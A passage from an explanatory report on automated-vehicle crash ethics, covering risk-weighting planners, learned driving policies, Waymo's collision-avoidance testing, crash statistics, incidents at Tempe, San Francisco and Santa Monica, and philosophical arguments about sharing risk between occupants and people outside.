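### Risk from the other driver's side

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from what the automated vehicle itself can see. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) objects that the same encounter can look different to another road user. A car overtaking in a driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who does not know the car is there.

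Their planner therefore makes two estimates for each other road user: the risk as the automated vehicle sees it, and the risk as it thinks the other person would see it. The second estimate uses the vehicle's own planned path, surrounded by the uncertainty that the other person probably has about it. The planner adds up each kind of risk over the next two seconds and averages it over the other road users. It can then minimise one of three costs:

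- egoistic, J_e: the risks from the automated vehicle's viewpoint
- altruistic, J_a: the risks from the other road users' viewpoints
- collective, J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

The rest of the cost function keeps the vehicle near its route and intended speed. The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US highway. They repeated each one with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other drivers.

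Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the automated vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic version gave the worst overall result. It put the automated vehicle at much greater risk than the collective version did, without consistently making others much safer.

The car also drove differently. In one merging scene, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but otherwise slowed down and joined behind the next car, where there was more room. At T-junctions it tended to let others pass first, while the egoistic version turned in front of them. It made nearly as much progress as the egoistic version, with both averaging about 52 m per run.

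These percentages come from the planner's own risk estimates, not injury counts. The other vehicles don't react here either, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models for predicting it are still at an early stage. They estimate severity with a kinetic-energy model that accounts for which parts of the vehicles collide and how fast the vehicles are moving, but not the angle between them.

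Estimating risk from a second viewpoint also has a conceptual problem, because a collision between two vehicles has one probability, whoever estimates it. A rider who doesn't see the swerve coming is in greater danger only because they will react late or not at all. A planner that modelled those reactions directly would account for the danger without a second viewpoint. Until such models are good enough, the second viewpoint is a reasonable substitute because it penalises manoeuvres that surprise other people.

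This would matter in the crate example, because an emergency swerve is one of the most surprising things a vehicle can do. On the invented figures, the egoistic version swerves, the altruistic one drives over the crate, and the collective one swerves by the same narrow margin as the simple sum. But the collective version brakes if the rider's uncertainty raises the rider-side estimate of the collision probability from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent.

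### Planners that learn to avoid risk

A sampling planner calculates the risk of each path while driving. A learned planner does most of that work during training, and its choice of path depends on what the training penalises.

*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) shows how little such a penalty may contain. A collision critic, a network that estimates the danger of each proposed movement, can reject the movement before the car makes it. The system learns from the reward

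r = progress × (1 if no collision, otherwise 0) − (1 if collision, otherwise 0)

The paper leaves out other signals because too many complicate the training. But this reward gives the same penalty for hitting a crate as for hitting a motorcyclist. If the crate counts as an obstacle, braking and driving over it both end in a certain collision and score −1. A swerve with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the rider scores better on average, so a planner that maximised this reward would swerve.

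*SAFER* (2026) focuses more on predicting the collision itself. Its planner uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop over the next few moments. For each predicted step, a separate classifier estimates the probability that a collision has already happened. The planner averages these probabilities over all the steps and subtracts a penalty proportional to the average.

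The average depends on when the crash happens. Over 20 steps, a collision that is certain to happen at step 5 gives 0.8, while one at step 15 gives 0.3. Braking lowers the average by postponing the impact, but making the impact gentler doesn't lower it further.

*SAFER* also points out that a classifier trained on driving data can learn to treat hard braking as a sign of an imminent collision, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. A planner that relied on that classifier would avoid braking when it needed to brake. *SAFER* addresses this by constraining how the predicted risk may change with braking. A similar problem could arise with swerving, since drivers also swerve mostly when something has gone wrong.

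Harm does enter the training in Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. They use safe reinforcement learning, which separates the reward for good driving from a cost that must stay within a budget. The cost is collision probability multiplied by harm, much as in the Munich planner. The agent looks for the driving policy π that solves

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J is the expected reward, D the expected total risk and η the budget. During training, a multiplier λ turns the budget into a price. It rises while the policy exceeds the budget, so risk becomes more expensive, and falls when there is room to spare. Nobody has to set the weight of risk by hand, but somebody still has to set η.

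Dangerous moments are rare in traffic recordings, so the agent revisits them disproportionately often in training. Li and Okhrin report that the agent reduced risk more than the baseline methods did on recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, while still driving well.

The budget applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can stay within it and still respond terribly to one crate in a million kilometres. The method for estimating collisions can also understate risk. To save time, it calculates a collision probability only if the car's planned path overlaps another road user's most likely path. In the crate case, the swerve passes 2.5 m from the rider's most likely position, so the outlines don't touch. As described, the method would put the rider's risk at zero instead of 0.006, which would make swerving look far safer than it is.

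*How to Brake?* (2025) studies tailgating with a model of three vehicles in a row. The first makes an emergency stop, the last starts braking after a delay, and a learned controller chooses how hard the middle one brakes. The middle car hits the one in front if it brakes too gently and is hit from behind if it brakes too hard. The model counts the harm to both vehicles in each collision. Choosing how hard to brake is closer to the real decision than choosing between full braking and none, since gentler braking can be enough to keep a tailgating truck from hitting the car.

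### Who should set the weights?

The choice in the crate case depends on how much weight to give equality, how far to discount a tailgater's risk, and how strongly to shrink the worst possible harm. These engineering parameters are value judgements, and no crash database contains them.

Geisslinger tried to obtain some of the weights from the public. In his online survey, each participant answered nine questions about two unnamed people who faced different risks. In the sample question, option A gives one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4, and the second a 20 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm. The total risk is 0.48 in both, but B spreads it more equally and A has the lower worst-case harm. Anyone who picks A gives worst-case harm more weight than equality. The nine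 answers together narrow down a person's weights.

On average, the 247 participants whose answers he used gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to total risk, 34.7 per cent to worst-case harm and 11.7 per cent to equality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from about 80 per cent of participants, compared with roughly 7 per cent if the answers were random. But 80 per cent of the participants were men, and most were German and young. Individual weights also varied widely.

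Transferring these weights to a car is harder than it seems because the survey questions used the worst harm as it stands, while the planner first raises it to the power of γ. As the crate example shows, the choice of γ alone can determine whether the 34.7 per cent has any effect. The engineer who sets γ would therefore decide how much the public's chosen weight matters.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner's principles more fundamentally. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Averaging only determines how often each principle prevails, without resolving the conflict between them.

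Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users to determine the parameters, but they also think it is important to let individual users choose. These aims conflict, because a passenger who gives their own safety more weight puts cyclists, who have no say, at greater risk. Carmakers also have an incentive to favour passengers, who are their customers. Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book, which Hölzer reviews, that the public has to decide whom to save. Their position is stronger for risks to people outside the vehicle, and it suggests that a public authority should set the parameters, rather than the owner or the manufacturer.

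Such an authority would do better to approve how a car behaves than to approve weights alone, because the effect of a weight depends on the exponent, the values of r and which people are counted. In most of Geisslinger's simulated scenarios, the principles led to similar trajectories, but in some the chosen positions two seconds ahead were more than 10 m apart. The authority could start by collecting scenarios where the principles differ this much, have the public debate what a car should do in them, and require each manufacturer to show what its software does.

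## What do automated vehicles on the road do?

Public records show how often some automated vehicles crash and which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They show much less about how the software chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo has published a detailed account of its emergency tests, but its results do not separate braking from swerving.

### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

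*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its software before it removes the human driver in a new area. Each test begins with a surprising move by another road user, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck. For the launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 of these scenarios in simulation. Of these, 48 per cent involved a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest involved another vehicle. Much of the sensor data came from encounters that Waymo staged on a test track, so the simulations included realistic noise. Engineers also repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies to check that the simulator did not undercount collisions.

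To pass, the software must do at least as well as a computer model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, which no human driver manages for a whole trip. The model's response time starts when the situation becomes surprising (Waymo, 2022), and it reacts faster to sudden events than to slow ones. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent.

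Waymo runs the model three times in each scenario, once braking without steering, once swerving left and once swerving right, and keeps the best result. This makes the model harder to beat than a real driver, who has to choose one response without knowing the outcome. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, calls the model pioneering because it covers both braking and evasive steering.

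Waymo compares the numbers of collisions and serious-injury events in 35 groups of similar scenarios. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian, 1.5 per cent for a child, or 5 per cent in a collision between vehicles. The software met the criteria, but Kusano and colleagues do not say by what margin or how often it steered.

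A threshold also hides differences in severity among the impacts above it. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, an average adult pedestrian reaches a 10 per cent risk at about 24 km/h, so a 10 per cent threshold would treat impacts at 25 and 60 km/h the same. Waymo uses different curves, but any threshold has this effect.

The test also leaves out much of the harm that makes the crate case difficult. After an evasive manoeuvre, the vehicle may be stopped in traffic or moving into another lane, where someone who had no part in the original conflict may hit it. Kusano and colleagues exclude this risk because they would have to predict what other road users would do. Software that braked hard in front of a tailgating truck, or swerved into the path of a motorcyclist, could therefore still pass the test.

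In one comparison of two software releases, the older release braked lightly and passed close by in some scenarios with a pedestrian crossing, while the newer one braked harder and earlier. The newer release had more simulated collisions in that group but still met the criteria, and Waymo accepted it as more conservative. That choice is defensible because a close pass leaves little room for error and a slower impact does less harm, but the older release would have ranked better on collision count alone.

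SAE, the engineering society, scheduled *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) for publication in April 2026. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a new human driver model that it developed with Delft University of Technology and uses to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. The related preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, tests the human driver model, not Waymo's vehicles. Four of its authors worked for Waymo.

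Academic simulations have compared braking and swerving directly, but without using any developer's vehicle. When Arab and colleagues' planner could steer, it avoided a truck in more than 90 per cent of cases at 30 to 36 km/h, but in only about 35 per cent at 72 km/h.

### What companies disclose about swerving

Most public evidence of robotaxis swerving consists of single video clips. In May 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov posted a clip from a Los Angeles freeway in which an out-of-control car hits the wall and stops in front of a Waymo, which steers around it (6abc, *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows*, 2026). *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026) describes an influencer's clip of a Tesla robotaxi in Austin swerving away from a Waymo that was turning onto the road.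 These clips show that the vehicles can swerve, but not how often they do so or what the software checked first.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View who took control of an automated vehicle after a car on the left moved abruptly towards its lane. The driver changed lanes, and the vehicle collided with a motorcyclist, who was injured. Waymo said that in simulation its software would have slowed down and shifted slightly within its own lane. This is the company's own reconstruction, but it is a rare public statement of which manoeuvre the software would have chosen.

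Zoox says that it tests collision avoidance in simulation. Figures that separate swerving from braking are hard to find for Zoox, Tesla, the automated truck operator Aurora, and Chinese robotaxi operators such as Baidu and Pony.ai. A useful disclosure would give the number of emergency swerves per million miles, how many took the vehicle out of its lane, and how many ended in contact with anyone.

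### How often do they crash?

Waymo's public data hub covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78. The human figure includes an upward correction for injury crashes not reported to the police.

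Independent researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar pattern in older data. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

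| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Cyclist involved | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The low rate of single-vehicle crashes is relevant to swerving because a vehicle that swerves and fails to recover often hits a tree or lands in a ditch. Waymo's hub lists two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with 72 expected from the human benchmark. Either Waymo's vehicles rarely swerve off the road, or they rarely injure anyone when they do. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes and is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The hub, which covers many more miles, reports 86 per cent fewer cyclist injury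 crashes than the benchmark.

The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show that a Waymo drives better than a careful person. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could have been injured.

Few other companies publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and can include all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them (95 per cent interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

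### Does hard braking get them hit from behind?

Rear-end crashes account for 88 of the roughly 182 injury crashes on Waymo's hub, or 48 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the human benchmark. But this share would rise even if Waymo's braking were perfect, because its vehicles have avoided most other kinds of crash. At intersections, for example, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while the benchmark predicts 404.

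The rate per mile is more informative. At the benchmark rate, human-driven vehicles would be involved in 169 rear-end injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, and would be hit from behind in about half of them, or 85. The hub doesn't split Waymo's 88 crashes by which vehicle was in front. If Jang's ratio applies to them, another driver ran into the Waymo in about 78. So other drivers may be causing injuries by hitting Waymos from behind only about 8 per cent less often than by hitting human drivers from behind.

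This estimate is rough because it combines data from different periods and levels of severity, but it falls within the interval of Teoh and colleagues, whose best estimate was a 40 per cent reduction. Both estimates are compatible with braking that is no more dangerous than a human driver's, and also with a vehicle that usually brakes smoothly but causes some crashes by stopping needlessly.

Jang considers whether abrupt braking could distort the results and finds no sign of it in how the vehicles were moving. In rear-end crashes, 52 per cent of automated vehicles and 65 per cent of human-driven vehicles were stationary at impact. This is weak reassurance, because a vehicle that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the one behind hits it, and a larger share of the automated vehicles were moving.

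Individual cases suggest that automated vehicles sometimes stop needlessly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* discusses a crash in which a Waymo had stopped on a freeway just after an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. It also cites a Miami passenger who wrote that a Waymo braked hard at the edge of its service area and blocked a ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it.

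Waymo points out that its statistics include crashes in which someone runs into a stopped Waymo. But to make its data comparable with police data, the hub counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The comparison therefore leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a motorcyclist.

To find out whether hard braking contributes to rear-end crashes, researchers would need the vehicle's deceleration before each crash, the gap to the vehicle behind, and the reason the software braked. They could then simulate the crash with gentler braking. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* already describes a suitable simulation, in which a following driver brakes or swerves after a realistic delay when the Waymo slows. If gentler braking prevented the rear-end crash without causing a collision ahead, the hard braking contributed to the rear-end crash.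 Researchers should also include hard stops that ended without a crash, to measure how risky a typical hard stop is.

### Tempe: an emergency brake that waited

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 report.

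The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and was about 110 m away, several times the distance it needed to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this would no longer work. Uber had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to act, but the operator had been looking at her phone. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision. The software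 was designed not to brake fully in that situation, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Hard braking would still have helped. If, 0.3 seconds after the software recognised the danger, the car had begun braking at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at about 38 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, that lower speed would have reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 80 to 29 per cent. Uber had designed the car to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, which ignored the benefit of a slower impact. Uber later removed the pause.

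### San Francisco: moving again after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove on, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7 mph (11 km/h).

Cruise told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is a common minimal risk manoeuvre, the fallback that brings a vehicle to a stable stop when it cannot continue safely. It makes sense after a minor collision on a fast road, where a car stopped in traffic is an obstacle. On a city street, a stopped car risks a fairly mild impact from behind, so even a small chance that someone is under the car is a strong reason not to move. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour.

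The case also shows that crash reports can omit important facts. NHTSA later penalised Cruise for initially leaving the dragging out of its reports. Much of what the public knows about these crashes comes from descriptions written by the companies, and Jang found that their wording can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but a language model reading the companies' descriptions recognised this in only seven.

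### Santa Monica: a child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo automated vehicle hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a tall SUV and the vehicle had braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

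The Waymo's earlier reaction explains that difference. If both braked at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the Waymo began braking about a quarter of a second before the modelled human. A vehicle has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the earlier braking made a large difference to the child.

But the Waymo's approach speed also mattered. If it had been going about 16 mph, only 1 mph slower, braking just as hard over the same distance would have stopped it completely, ignoring the child's own movement. The comparison with a human driver doesn't address approach speed, because it apparently starts both at 17 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the vehicle had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, and the NTSB is also investigating. Johansson and Nilsson's proposal to slow down wherever a surprise would be hard to handle applies directly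 here.

### Los Angeles: a wrong-way driver

In September 2026, an SUV crossed three lanes of traffic at an intersection in Los Angeles and drove towards a Waymo in the right-hand lane. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the description Waymo sent to NHTSA. The Waymo "began to slow to yield", the two vehicles met head-on, and the impact pushed the Waymo backwards into a streetlight. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with reported serious injuries.

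The crash resembles the thought experiment of the oncoming truck, but the description omits the speeds and whether there was room to steer. The SUV was also moving across the road, so steering might have put the Waymo in its path.

As with the truck, slowing down could have made the impact milder. Suppose the SUV was travelling at 60 mph and the Waymo at 30 mph, and both weighed the same. Each would have a delta-v of 45 mph, or 30 mph if the Waymo had stopped first. On Wang's curve for frontal crashes, stopping would lower the risk of serious injury for the people in both vehicles from about 58 to 11 per cent. The actual benefit depends on how much the Waymo had slowed, which the description doesn't give.

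### Avride: unsafe lane changes

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, whose test vehicles had been in 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin. Every vehicle had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one crash caused a minor injury. According to The Machine Record's summary, the vehicles had changed lanes into or in front of other vehicles, failed to slow down for slow or stopped ones, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. NHTSA said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen.

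In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because older software could make them change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The company was to update them all by the end of that month.

The recall doesn't mention emergency swerves, but they depend on the same ability to judge whether the next lane is free. The car that meets the crate has 1.4 seconds, whereas a vehicle making an ordinary lane change can wait several seconds for a gap and abandon the attempt if it can't confirm that the lane is free.

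## How should risk be shared between occupants and people outside?

In the crate case, a car that protects only its occupants swerves, and one that protects only people outside drives over the crate. Most proposals fall between these two, and a single number can place them. Let w be the weight of a risk to someone outside, relative to the same risk to an occupant:

R(u) = R_occupants(u) + w · R_outside(u)

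When w = 1, everyone counts equally and the car swerves. Swerving remains the best response until w reaches 1.5. The car brakes when w is between 1.5 and about 1.67, and drives over the crate when w is higher. An engineer who decides only that people outside deserve "a bit more" protection therefore can't tell what the car will do.

### The case for the occupants

Passengers pay for the ride and trust the vehicle with their lives, so the company owes them care, much as a bus company does. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a passenger may see the vehicle as acting on her behalf and expect it to favour her and her family. They accept some partiality, as long as the vehicle also considers everyone else. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so even if it obliges the company to fit good airbags, it can't reduce what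 the company owes to a cyclist who never agreed to it.

A vehicle also has more certain information about its occupants than about people outside. It can detect which seats are in use, but may estimate only a 30 per cent chance that there is a motorcyclist in the next lane. The risk calculation already accounts for this doubt by multiplying the harm to the rider by 30 per cent. Giving occupants extra priority because protecting them is more likely to save someone would count the doubt twice.

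The most practical argument against requiring automated vehicles to minimise casualties, even at their passengers' expense, is that fewer people might buy them. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked 393 Americans how likely they were to buy an automated vehicle. The median answer was 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate how the vehicles acted in a crash, and 21 if it imposed this requirement. If buyers behaved this way, the requirement could increase deaths by keeping safer vehicles off the road.

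That fear looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Robotaxi passengers already ride without knowing how the software would rank them against a pedestrian. They would also lose little if it didn't favor them. At Waymo's rate of injury crashes, someone who rides 10,000 miles a year would be in one about every 150 years, and few of those crashes would involve a choice between victims. Berkey (2020) argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that companies should explain this safety benefit to customers instead of giving in to their wish for priority.

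One of Berkey's examples shows the harm that priority could cause. A human driver swerves to avoid an animal, and the car stops across both lanes of a country road. An automated SUV is too close to stop. If it drives on, it will almost certainly kill the passenger in the stopped car. If it steers into a concrete wall, its own occupant has a 30 per cent risk of serious injury and a 2 per cent risk of death. If it crosses to the far shoulder, its occupant will probably be unhurt, but there is a 70 per cent chance that an oncoming truck swerves into the stopped car. If the truck does so, there is a 90 per cent chance that both people in the car die.

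The expected number of deaths is about 1 for driving on, 0.02 for the wall and 1.26 for the far shoulder. A vehicle that puts its occupant's safety first chooses the shoulder, even though that option has the most expected deaths.

Berkey's main objection is about fairness. He expects wealthier people to get automated vehicles first, so occupant priority would shift danger from them to people who can only afford cars they drive themselves. Cheap robotaxi rides would weaken this objection, as he partly acknowledges. He is also troubled that carmakers already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants and endanger others. He thinks a company must not be the first to sell occupant-first vehicles, but that it would probably be acceptable for competitors to follow once one had. This is a good reason to have a common rule, because without one, a single company's breach could free the others from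 the duty.

### The case for people outside

Pedestrians endanger nobody by walking, and cyclists endanger others only slightly. People in vehicles bring the weight and speed that make a crash dangerous, and they benefit from the trip. Berkey therefore thinks they should bear more of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists. He suggests that it may be wrong for a vehicle to swerve into one pedestrian even when that is the only way to protect several occupants.

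Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of self-defence. A person can become liable to harm, meaning that they lose their right not to suffer it, without deserving it or being to blame. In his example, a freak accident sends Jerry's well-maintained car out of control towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is the one liable to harm, because only he chose an activity that he knew might endanger someone.

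Kauppinen allows that a human driver in this position might be permitted to save herself, because morality can't demand every sacrifice. A programmer has no such excuse, since their own life is not at stake. Jerry was careful, so his liability is small. Kauppinen suggests the car could reflect this by choosing at random, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey.

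The lottery would be hard to defend to Janey's family, who would learn that the software could have spared her but drew lots instead. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object to the idea behind it, arguing that a rider whose car crashes did nothing that other riders don't do and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but doesn't settle who should bear the harm.

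His own conditions cause more trouble. A person is not liable if avoiding the risky activity would have required an unreasonable sacrifice, as it would for someone driving a heart-attack patient to hospital. This exception could also cover a blind person who has no other way to get to work. A small child did not choose to ride in the first place. The vehicle usually can't distinguish these passengers from Jerry.

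"People outside" is also too broad a group for this argument. The driver behind the automated car chose to drive, just as the car's occupants chose to ride, so there is no reason to rank that driver above them. A motorcyclist also chose to ride, but on a machine that is much less dangerous to others. If people in the following car get a weight of 1 and only the motorcyclist gets more, the automated car brakes for the crate once the motorcyclist's weight exceeds about 1.17, and no higher weight makes it drive over the crate instead. Braking is therefore a much more stable choice than it was with a single weight for everyone outside.

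### Least harm, equal shares and the worst-off

The rule of least total harm ignores whether a person is inside or outside the vehicle. Its best defence is that people don't know before a trip which they will be when something goes wrong. Someone who rides in a robotaxi in the morning and cycles home in the evening does best overall under the rule that injures the fewest people. Berkey, who wants the risks of the road shared equally, argues that minimising total harm comes close to this, because nobody can predict who will be inside and who will be outside. The argument is weaker for people who cycle everywhere, since they are always outside.

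Adding up harms also lets many small ones outweigh a large one. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide that destroys a thousand empty parked cars. He thinks the driver should set off the rockslide, whatever the total cost. He would therefore count a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the others at stake.

This could change the response to the crate, because braking mostly risks minor injuries, while swerving could kill a motorcyclist. If minor injuries can't count against a death, the car should brake. But the death is unlikely, and people accept a small risk of killing someone whenever they drive to a restaurant, so it is hard to argue that any chance of death outweighs any number of injuries.

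A rule for the worst-off compares individuals instead of totals and protects whoever would do worst. If "worst-off" means at the highest risk, the car brakes for the crate, because braking puts no group at a risk above 0.004. The rule's weakness is that it gives thirty people in danger no more weight than one.

These three views often lead to the same choice. In another of Berkey's cases, an automated car meets a bus on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus, with 31 people aboard, will probably go over the edge, and the expected number of deaths is 28. If the car hits the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10 per cent risk of dying. Least harm, equal shares and concern for the worst-off all favour hitting the wall, and only occupant priority could favour staying in the lane.

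### Less weight for those who caused the danger

Kauppinen also applies liability to people in the road. In his example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by steering towards a man on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she must not, because the students created the danger and the man did not. In a second version, the three are marathon runners sent into traffic by a misleading sign. Because they had no way of knowing about the danger, Kauppinen thinks all four people have an equal claim, and the driver should steer towards the one man rather than hit the three runners.

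On this view, people are liable if they acted voluntarily, could have known that their action might put someone in danger, and had a reasonable alternative. The truck's camera would record much the same scene in both stories. Kauppinen concludes that current software cannot apply his principle, and suggests that humans might take over where such judgements matter. But few humans could make the judgement in a second or two either, and he accepts that handing over control would probably cause more accidents.

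The Munich planner instead gives less weight to anyone who breaks a traffic rule. Rule-breaking is easier to detect but a poor guide to responsibility. A seven-year-old who runs into the road after a ball breaks the same rule as the students. If a car is tailgating, giving less weight to everyone in it also reduces protection for the children in the back seat. Giving slightly less weight to the driver alone would be fairer, although the automated vehicle can't hit the driver without hitting the passengers.

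### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory can represent several of these positions. Every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how strongly society wants that kind of person protected. A "moral profile" then specifies how to combine claims and valences.

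The method applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. The vehicle calculates the harm to each road user as

h = c · Δv, with c = 1 / (1 − P)

P is the probability of a serious injury at that delta-v. Each action has an 80 per cent chance of going as planned and a 20 per cent chance of ending in a neighbouring position, and the vehicle averages the harm over these outcomes. It treats a collision as severe above a delta-v of 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for an occupant in a frontal crash.

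The paper compares two profiles. The "risk-averse altruist" protects the person with the highest valence unless its passengers are in severe danger. The "threshold egoist" protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence is in severe danger. In the simulation, a car carrying three people must hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the car's passengers have the lowest.

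| Speed | Risk-averse altruist | Threshold egoist |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would put the passengers in severe danger, so a car with the altruist profile switches to protecting them and ignores the danger to the pedestrian. It therefore runs over the pedestrian at the speed where this is most likely to kill. The egoist profile does the opposite for the same reason. Each profile checks the danger to only one side before it switches, and at higher speeds both sides are in severe danger.

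The harm measure adds to the problem. At the higher speed, it assigns nearly equal harm to the pedestrian if the car hits them (15.7) and to the passengers if it hits the wall (15.8). By the injury curves used earlier, however, the risk of serious injury would be about 57 per cent for the pedestrian and 14 per cent for each passenger. The case for hitting the wall would be stronger under a profile that compared these risks directly.

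### Three moral theories on one street

De Moura and colleagues also simulated three moral theories without using valences. In their scenario, a car moves into the opposite lane to avoid two pedestrians, and another vehicle suddenly appears directly ahead.

The utilitarian policy picks the action with the lowest total expected harm. The contractarian policy, based on Rawls, starts from the action that spreads harm most evenly, then looks for one that reduces the largest harm without making anyone else worse off. The egalitarian policy multiplies each person's expected harm by the square of its distance from the average and picks the action with the lowest total.

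The car hit a pedestrian under all three policies, at 11 km/h under the utilitarian policy, 14 km/h under the contractarian and 16 km/h under the egalitarian. Under the egalitarian policy, the car accelerated and chose an action predicted to hit both pedestrians, with a total harm of 10.8. An alternative would have hit only one, with a total harm of 5.8, but the policy favoured the first action because a second victim raises the average harm and so makes the first victim's harm less unequal. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this policy had the worst consequences of the three and suggest that a different formula might work better.

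They set c to 1 for everyone because the speeds were low, which treats a pedestrian as no more fragile than a person in a car. This probably determined the utilitarian result. By the earlier injury curves, a pedestrian hit at 11 km/h has about a 3 per cent risk of serious injury. With one person in each vehicle, hitting the other vehicle would carry a combined risk of about 1.5 per cent, so a utilitarian car using those curves would have hit the vehicle.

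### Steering towards the helmet

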